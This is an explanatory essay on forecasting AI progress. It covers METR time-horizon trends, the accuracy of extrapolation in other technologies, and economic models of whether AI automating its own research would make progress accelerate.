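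The model with two S-curves is harder to test because it allows fast growth until about June 2026, just when METR's original scale stopped giving usable values. The ECI had not slowed by September, but three months is too short to show much. The more general claim may well hold even if that date is wrong. In a simplified version with several S-curves multiplied together, each curve adds to the growth rate until its inflection point and almost nothing afterwards. Growth then slows step by step unless a new technology adds another curve. METR's trend has become steeper since 2024, so at least one has been added. Ge and colleagues accept that continued exponential growth is plausible, and their disagreement with METR is about whether more breakthroughs will arrive in time.

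A trend line's only input is the date, so the fit would be the same whether the growth came from compute, new training methods or AI's help with research. These causes could end at very different times, and the line can't show how long the growth will last. Kwa and colleagues estimate that AI will reach a one-month horizon in about mid-2029, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. The interval includes noise in the tasks, runs and models. It leaves out changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty.

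### Horizons and useful work

Whether progress looks exponential depends as much on the chosen unit as on the progress itself. Over the same two years, the ECI has risen linearly while the time horizon has risen exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so a test can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds an example of this problem in the time horizon. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a model's time horizon can double almost four times across that range with only a small improvement in ability.

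How long a task takes also depends on who does it. When METR tested models on changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as one would predict from the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon would then cover work that takes a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work such as limited resources and changing conditions. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both. This suggests that the trend line for messier tasks is lower but has about the same slope, at least for tasks that a computer can score.

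Many jobs also need much higher reliability than 50%, and METR's data provide little information about success rates near 100%. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its 99% horizon would then be about 1/69 of its 50% horizon, compared with about 1/200 under METR's logistic curve with a β of 0.86. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes under Ord's model and three and a half minutes under METR's curve.

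Some developers now publish results from their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. To compare these with METR's trend, one can treat each group as tasks of a single length (2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a log scale) and draw a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

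| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon on real research tasks is far below the 12 hours or more that leading models had reached on METR's tasks, but it has grown nearly as fast. The 80% horizon has barely changed, because the October curve is flatter. The 80% estimate is uncertain, since it relies on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any OpenAI included. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work as the models improved. If they assigned harder tasks, the true progress was faster.

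Much of the dispute over METR's plot comes from the same split between 50% and 80% reliability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolated 80% horizons with company data and finds them 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures suggest this at 80% reliability, but at 50% the gap is large and much steadier. A forecast of what AI can do unsupervised should therefore use something closer to Naam's comparison. The 50% horizon is more relevant when someone checks the output and a failed attempt does little harm.

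Neither covers work that nobody knows how to score automatically. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters do not yet have a trend line to extend for tasks like these because there is no long record of results.

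## How accurate has trend extrapolation been?

METR's series is too short to show how long such trends usually last. Other technologies have decades of data, which researchers have used to test extrapolation by hindcasting. They fit a curve to the data up to a past year and compare its forecasts with what happened next.

### Hindcasts of other technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six formulas forecast the inflation-adjusted unit cost of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage a year. With every formula, errors grew the further ahead the forecast was. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. One formula, which combined the effects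 of time and production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison.

The test shows that errors grow. To work out how fast, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average change per year (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. With an ordinary trend line, a bad year has no lasting effect, because the next year's cost is expected to be back on the line. In a random walk, the next year starts from wherever the shock left the cost. A forecaster should therefore extend the trend from the latest value. If the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

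K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate, and the second from the error in the estimated slope, which has a larger effect the further ahead the trend is extended. With m = 5, the typical error is 1.1K after one year, 3.2K after five and 5.5K after ten.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula against more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because unusually good years tend to follow each other, as do bad ones. Once the model allowed for this, it matched the errors well.

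The method gives wide ranges even for a technology with a long record. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after their price had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years, with a K of 0.15. Those figures imply a price of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.20. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, although there were fewer forecasts to judge by. The test somewhat favors trend lines. The researchers removed 13 of the original 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. Someone forecasting in the middle of that record could not have known which ones to remove. Still, expert forecasts can be much less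 accurate. For several decades, they underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

The most accurate formula in the 2013 comparison, by a small margin, was Wright's law. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane falls as a power of the number built so far:

cost = b·x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production and b and w are constants. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Moore's law, by contrast, has costs falling with the calendar, however much anyone produces.

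The two laws forecast about equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production x grows as e^(0.2t) and cost falls as e^(−0.1t), then eliminating t gives cost proportional to x^(−0.5), which is Wright's law with w = 0.5. Nagy and colleagues found production growing and cost falling exponentially in almost every dataset. The later study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws forecast by forecast and found that in the vast majority of cases both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

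Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. In the example, if production growth halves to e^(0.1t), Wright's law predicts that cost will fall half as fast, while Moore's law predicts that it will keep falling at the same rate. AI forecasters face the same choice when they decide whether to plot ability against release date or compute. Both lines have looked straight while compute grew steadily, so their past accuracy is weak evidence about which to trust if compute growth slows.

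### A curve that reached infinity in 2026

The random walk assumes that the average growth rate is constant. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve whose growth rate rises. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, cooperate, so a bigger population is better at overcoming its limits and grows faster. From 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, they got

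N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. This is a hyperbola, and it goes to infinity in late 2026. The team gave the date as Friday 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. In the feedback equation dA/dt = k·A^ε, the curve corresponds to an ε of about 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

The fit was close, with a typical deviation of only 7% over nearly two thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years. They also pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, which is true if one counts years since the time of Christ. But each doubling on their curve takes half of the time left, so the last 4% contains infinitely many doublings.

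The curve also did well after publication. Here are its values for the middle of four years, with the milestones that Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives for the actual population:

| Year | Hyperbola | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
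| 2022 | 42 billion | 8 billion |

In 1960, mathematicians extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would reach infinity. Their forecast was more accurate in the 1960s and 1970s than demographers' conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low, according to an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall summarised in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says the population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993, but Willms' *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says it was still ahead in 1994.

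Yet the growth rate had started to fall 30 years earlier. It peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The hyperbola implies only 1.6% for that year, so the population got ahead of the curve, and the curve took decades to catch up. Someone who checked only the population would have thought the forecast was holding up long after its central assumption had failed.

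The extrapolation failed because population growth was accelerating for a reason that could not last. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that population had boomed because better sanitation, nutrition and medicine kept more children alive. Death rates can fall only so far, and families tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. The birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster had described the pattern correctly just as it stopped holding.

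The long record may also have been less uniform than it looked. Yakovenko re-examined population data back to 10,000 BCE in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* and found that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. If so, most of the two thousand years covered by the 1960 curve would give a forecaster little information about what drove recent growth.

### Compute after 2018

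AI forecasting has also had a trend that was too steep to last. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5-fold growth a year.

Growth in training compute slowed almost at once. OpenAI's chart ended in late 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself. GPT-3, released in mid-2020, used at most about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the 2018 rate, it would have used more than 500 times as much. Growth then picked up, but not to that rate. Training compute grew an estimated 800- to 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 3, whereas at the 2018 rate it would have grown 110,000-fold.

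Cost explains much of the slowdown. If a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, spending on the largest run must grow 8.2-fold a year to keep up the 2018 trend, which would turn a $10 million run into a $370 billion run in five years. Developers had also made some gains that they could not repeat at the same pace, such as moving from a few processors to hundreds working in parallel. The trend line was also steeper because it ended with AlphaGo Zero, which was unusually expensive for its time. Compute still grew exponentially, at four- to fivefold a year over the longer run, so anyone who had expected growth to stop would also have been wrong.

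### METR's line after a year

METR's trend erred in the opposite direction: its forecast was too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have reached 3.2 hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6, 346 days later. The measured value was about 12 hours, 3.8 times as much. The trend line would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, 13 months after that release.

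METR's change of tasks may explain some of the gap, because the slope comes from the original task suite and both horizons come from the revised one. If the revision raised Opus 4.6's horizon by 56%, as it did GPT-5's, and didn't change Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, Opus 4.6's horizon on the original suite would be 7.7 hours, still 2.4 times the forecast. METR's March 2026 correction probably has the opposite effect. The 60-minute starting value predates it and may be slightly too high, which would raise the forecast and make the gap look smaller.

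Even the fast end of the slope's confidence interval, a doubling time of 166 days, gives a forecast of only 4.2 hours. Such an interval describes how well a straight line fits past models and leaves out the shocks that accumulate in a random walk.

A shorter window would have done better here. The 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 alone gives a forecast of a little over five hours. For older technologies, by contrast, Farmer and Lafond got smaller errors as they lengthened the window from 4 years to 16. One model isn't enough to overturn their result, but the result depends on the underlying rate being stable, and the rate for AI seems to have changed in 2024.

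### Experts and scenarios

Forecasters who did not rely on a single trend line also underestimated AI's progress on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across this question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%.

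Four related questions are too few to measure anyone's calibration, meaning whether events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. But longer-range forecasts have shifted in the same direction. The same paper reports that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in one year, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Changes this large in a year show that the forecasts were not precise to within a decade.

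The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, instead overestimated the pace of progress. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027, based on a model in which progress accelerates. Its authors later compared the scenario with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which a later grading raised to about 75%. At 65%, a development predicted for two years after publication would take just over three years, and at 75% it would take two years and eight months. They deserve credit for publishing the comparison, though they chose both which predictions to grade and how to combine them.

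### How wide should the interval be?

Past forecasts have missed in both directions, so their errors don't justify shifting every AI forecast the same way. Forecasts of ability based on long averages or expert judgement have mostly been too low. Forecasts that extended a burst of growth, as the 2018 compute trend did, or assumed an early acceleration, as *AI 2027* did, have been too high. This suggests that a forecast extending METR's steep slope since 2024 is more likely to overshoot than one using the 207-day line.

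The hindcasts offer a rough guide to the size of the error. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. A doubling time of 207 days is a continuous growth rate of 1.22 a year, for which their two fitted relations give a K of 0.59 or 0.95. With six years of past data and an allowance for good and bad years that cluster, their formula gives these 80% ranges for a forecast of the time horizon:

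| Years ahead | Error either way, K = 0.59 | Error either way, K = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2-fold, or 8 months | 3.7-fold, or 13 months |
| 2 | 4.3-fold, or 14 months | 11-fold, or 23 months |
| 4 | 12-fold, or 24 months | 54-fold, or 39 months |

The figures in months express the same errors as time along the trend line. The 3.8-fold error for Opus 4.6 is far outside the narrower one-year range and just outside the wider one.

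The calculation applies error estimates from technology costs to time horizons, which are a different kind of measure and have grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. The fastest, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 a year. The calculation is still a better starting point than the scatter around a fitted line, because the hindcasts include real changes of trend. Kwa and colleagues' forecast of a one-month time horizon, made about four years ahead, has an 80% interval roughly two years wide. By this calculation, the interval should be between four and six and a half years wide.

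## When would AI research feedback make progress accelerate?

In the hindcasts, people did nearly all the research that made each technology cheaper. AI may be different, because an AI system can do some of the work of building its successor. Whether this accelerates progress depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the research gets harder. People have argued about that since the 1960s, at first mostly without equations.

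### From Good's argument to a dispute over returns

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His argument establishes that there is a feedback loop, but not how strong it is. If one machine improves on the last by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

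Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put numbers on the loop. The price of computing had been halving about every four years. He assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so it would double once there were as many artificial ones as human ones. Let c be the size of the whole research community (starting at 1), x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial scientists:

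dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c

The constant 0.173 is ln 2 / 4, which gives the four-year halving time when c is 1. As computing gets cheaper, each dollar buys more artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper still, and c reaches infinity at a finite date. This takes about 11 years if the yearly budget can initially buy a tenth of the human community's capacity. Solomonoff calculated 4.6 years for ten times that budget and 21.5 years for a tenth of it. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that date, and instead predicted at least 100-fold growth over the 11 years.

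*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a simpler version that leaves out money. Artificial researchers run on the computers they improve, so the researchers double in speed whenever the computers do. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Both versions assume that every doubling takes the same amount of research, which has not been true of computer chips.

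Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about how much added intelligence would help produce further gains in intelligence. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the range of views using k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to in a nuclear chain reaction.

If k is below 1, the feedback dies out. Suppose an AI gets ln w units of improvement from w units of work. With 1,000 units of work, it gains 6.908 units. If it adds that gain to its effort, it gains 6.915 the next time, and the gain barely grows after that.

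If k is just above 1, growth is steady. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description. The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Any one AI would be small beside it, so AI would raise the growth rate gradually. (Gradually does not mean slightly: Hanson predicted that the economy would eventually double every month to every year.)

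Yudkowsky argued for a k well above 1. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took for the step before, which suggests that intelligence does not get drastically harder to improve. And people have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software.

The historical evidence on both sides is inconclusive. The world economy grew steadily while the population was also growing, so its growth is compatible with strongly diminishing returns. Yudkowsky admits that the comparison with evolution is heavily oversimplified. An AI that can rewrite itself has a feedback loop that people lack, but it could still run out of easy improvements.

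### The standard model

A model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 can represent all three cases. Applied to AI, with A for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour, it is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant for the productivity of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, because many of them try the same things. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve only half the growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled.

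With a fixed workforce, efficiency growth slows whenever β is above zero. Growth stays steady if the workforce grows just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research, and efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is 2, a workforce that grows by 10% a year can keep efficiency growing by about 20% a year.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C (which here stands for compute, not ability). If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C·A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

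dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the feedback equation dA/dt = k·A^ε, with ε = 1+λ−β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month and never duplicate each other's work. One researcher starts alone and needs two papers to double efficiency, which takes two months. There are then two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, they take three months, and if the one after needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half,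 and if the number of papers keeps rising by 50% each time, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time.

For an example closer to AI, suppose that efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. The growth rate is then g₀ = ln 3, or about 1.1, and the solution for the growth rate after t years is

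g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ−β)·g₀·t)

The table shows efficiency, starting from 1, and the growth rate as a multiple of its starting value:

| Years | Efficiency, λ−β = 0.5 | Growth rate | Efficiency, λ−β = 0 | Efficiency, λ−β = −0.5 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 0.55 |
| 1.64 | 100 | 10 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 0.53 |
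| 1.82 | infinite | infinite | 7.4 | 4.0 | 0.50 |

After a year, efficiency in the accelerating case is only about twice what it is in the fading case. Published estimates of a single year's algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of two, so an observer could easily fail to tell the two cases apart until late in the period.

The letter r doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than the ratio λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, Ord's r is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but they give different results for how fast. Starting from a yearly tripling, the equation diverges after three years with an exponent of 1.3. Mistakenly using the ratio, 2, as the exponent would shorten that to 11 months.

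The model's simplifications could push the result in either direction. It uses a single variable, A, for both the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run a copy of it. Most data are about training, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run them. Forethought assumes that training and running efficiency improve at about the same rate. The model also lets AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord therefore calls its result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. It is a lower bound only if extra researchers are as useful as the equation assumes, even though the computers available for their experiments stay fixed.

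Using a power of A in the equation is also a choice, and it rules out growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date. Ord gives an alternative in which AI researchers learn a little from each other, so each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of how many there are. Then dA/dt = k·A·ln A. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, which is an extreme acceleration, but efficiency is finite on every date. A rise in growth rates from 10% a month to 20% and then 30% would therefore be evidence of acceleration, but not of an approaching singularity. Ord also finds that singularities are harder to reach when the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

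### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop and add up the results. The standard model is a special case of this rule, with two loops. Efficiency affects its own improvement directly, with an elasticity of 1−β. It also acts through AI labour, since 1% more efficiency gives 1% more AI researchers, who raise the pace of improvement by λ%. The sum is 1−β+λ, which exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β.

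A forecaster can change one link in the general rule without rebuilding the rest. For instance, people will probably do part of the research for a while. If 1% more AI labour raises total research effort by only s%, the second loop is λ·s instead of λ, and growth accelerates if r·s is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, s equals the share of the budget that goes on AI labour. With r at 2, growth accelerates if s is above a half, so acceleration could begin while people still did much of the work. With r at 0.8, growth would not accelerate even if AI did all the research.

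Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, because full automation makes s equal to 1 but r also has to be above 1. Some writers nevertheless include automation in their definition of recursive self-improvement. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors list three uses of the term: any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement, feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and improvement with no people involved. They avoid it as a technical term because of this ambiguity, which means that two people can agree that AI has begun to improve itself but expect entirely different results.

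Full automation could still bring a large jump in the pace of progress. If it multiplied the research workforce by 100 and λ were 0.5, progress would immediately become ten times as fast. Whether it then sped up or slowed down would depend on r. Forethought thinks efficiency doubles about every six months, and guesses that it might double every month or two once AI has taken over the research. In an example with r at 0.7 and no duplicated effort, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress is slowing, efficiency rises about 30-fold in ten months. For safety planning, the size of the initial jump could matter as much as whether r is above or below 1.

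The elasticities can also change as AI improves. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. When AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the whole training run becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold gain adds only 9%, and the total gain stays below a factor of two until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. The sum of the loops can start above 1 and later fall below it, so a forecaster can't predict the whole course of an acceleration from one measurement of that sum.

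### Narrow abilities and broad ones

The models so far treat ability as one quantity, but the feedback loop depends only on the abilities that AI research requires. Cunningham and colleagues split ability in two. Narrow ability helps to improve algorithms, and broad ability determines what AI can do for the rest of the economy. Both depend on algorithmic efficiency, but only narrow ability feeds back into it, so efficiency could accelerate while broad ability grew steadily or even slowed down.

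Broad ability will accelerate too only if efficiency gains keep improving it. Suppose the loops add up to 1.2, so the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 15% each time efficiency doubles. Suppose too that each further efficiency gain helps broad ability less, because some other input is scarce, such as data on work that is hard to score. If the elasticity of broad ability with respect to efficiency falls by 0.3% for every 1% rise in efficiency, the total for broad ability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Its growth rate then falls by about 7% with each doubling of efficiency, even though the growth rate of efficiency keeps rising.

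Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate than broad ones. They expect this mainly in software, mathematics, games and other work that a computer can check. METR's newer tests are consistent with this, since models do worse on tasks that need judgement, though a gap in performance does not imply a gap in growth rates.

Narrow gains might also spread. A system that only optimises algorithms could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly every task. But narrowness could weaken the feedback loop if AI research needs judgement that models lack. An AI that is very good at tuning training code but cannot tell which research directions are promising would speed up the tuning and leave people to choose the directions. The disagreement is largely about how much of AI research a computer can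 score.

The choice of measure can produce the same split. Ord considers a system's average time between mistakes, which goes to infinity as its success rate rises to 100%, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of task. METR's time horizon is similar. A model with an infinite horizon could reliably do METR's kind of task at any length, but it could still be poor at learning on the job or at having original ideas. Ord likewise argues that unlimited effective compute would not guarantee success at work whose quality no algorithm can judge.

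### A chain reaction as a comparison

In December 1942, physicists under Enrico Fermi built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago and slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. Each neutron in the pile led, on average, to k neutrons in the next generation. While k was below 1, the number of neutrons rose each time they moved the rod and then levelled off. When k reached 1.0006, the number kept climbing and doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down. A pile is called critical when its reaction can sustain itself.

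Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R_AI = χ·a / σ

Here a is the extra research productivity that a gain in AI ability could bring, χ is the share of it that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If ability is the logarithm of efficiency and AI does all the research, then χ·a = λ and σ = β in the standard model, so R_AI equals r.

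The comparison helps separate the strength of a feedback loop from its speed. The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled slowly because about 0.6% of its neutrons came out with a delay, and k was above 1 only because of them. According to Yudkowsky, if k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times as fast. In Burtsev's model, too, the time an improvement takes to lead to better research limits the speed of progress, and more money or people speed it up without changing R_AI. AI could therefore improve quickly with R_AI below 1, or R_AI could pass 1 with no visible change in pace.

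Feedback can still amplify a gain below the threshold. In a pile with k at 0.9, each added neutron leads to a total of ten, counting itself. Burtsev's simulations show a similar effect. Without feedback, the simulated AI reaches two levels of ability after 24 and 96 years. With weak feedback and R_AI always below 1, it takes 21 and 74 years. In the next scenario, it takes 13 and 25 years, although R_AI peaks at only about 1.06 and drops below 1 again before the AI reaches the first level. A slightly weaker loop would have stayed below the threshold and produced almost the same dates. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data, so the dates are not forecasts. The simulations suggest that crossing 1 matters less than how far R_AI rises above it and how long it stays there.

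Burtsev's version also covers several companies at once. Suppose two companies each have an R_AI of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries through publications, staff moves and shared tools. Together they have an R_AI of 1.1. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, so assessing them separately would miss the acceleration they could sustain together.

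However, the two thresholds separate different kinds of growth. In a pile, the number of neutrons is constant when k is exactly 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1. In the standard model, efficiency already grows exponentially when r is exactly 1, and faster than that when r is above 1. The number of neutrons therefore corresponds to the growth rate of AI, not its ability, so exponential progress in AI is not evidence that AI research has gone critical in this sense.

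A nuclear pile is also passive. As Yudkowsky notes, its uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out or rearrange themselves around it. But researchers who run short of compute can switch to methods that need less of it, which could raise k again.

The most practical difference is that nobody can calculate r for AI research. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Small differences in r also have large effects. If λ−β is 0.05, each doubling of efficiency takes 3.4% less time than the last, and if it is −0.05, each takes 3.5% more. No current measure of efficiency could distinguish the two cases over a few doublings. Yet if efficiency starts out tripling yearly, it goes to infinity after 18 years in the first case, while in the second its growth rate has halved by then.

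## How strong is the feedback according to the data?

Nobody can calculate r for AI research from first principles, so forecasters estimate it from the decades people have spent improving AI software. If the software's efficiency doubled more often than the research effort behind it, r was above 1 for human researchers. Forecasters assume r would be about the same for AI researchers.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

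In the standard model, efficiency grows at the rate g_A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β), where R is research effort. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how that growth rate itself changes:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ·g_R − β·g_A

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency growth is steady, the left side is zero, so r = λ/β = g_A/g_R. For example, if efficiency triples every year while research effort grows 2.3-fold, r is ln 3 / ln 2.3, or about 1.3.

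The shortcut works only on a balanced growth path. Suppose the true r is 1, with λ and β both 0.5, and that efficiency and effort have long grown at a continuous rate of 0.4 a year. A hiring boom then raises effort growth to 0.9. Efficiency growth takes time to respond, so the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth drops at once from 1 to 0.44, and three years later it is only about 0.76. Something like this may have happened in AI, because staff numbers at leading companies have more than doubled each year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Cunningham and colleagues consider balanced growth a reasonable assumption for the past, when algorithmic progress was smooth, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up research.

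Research effort is also hard to measure, because it combines researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these inputs, weighted by each one's share of spending. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a calculation by Ho and Whitfill in which about two thirds of spending goes on compute and the rest on staff. Compute grows 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, so effort grows 3.2-fold. With efficiency tripling each year, r is 0.96, compared with 1.3 when only staff are counted. Companies don't publish these shares, so outsiders have to guess them.

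### Estimates for AI and other fields

The best-known evidence from other industries is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper's finding that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed many more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. But r can still be above 1 in such a field. For example, if a technology improves at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year while research effort grows at 0.06, r is 5.

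For software, most estimates come from researchers at Epoch AI, including Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). In 2025, Ho and Whitfill added new estimates for three subfields of AI. These are the results that Forethought, Tadepalli and Chan and colleagues report:

| Field | Estimate by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
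| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
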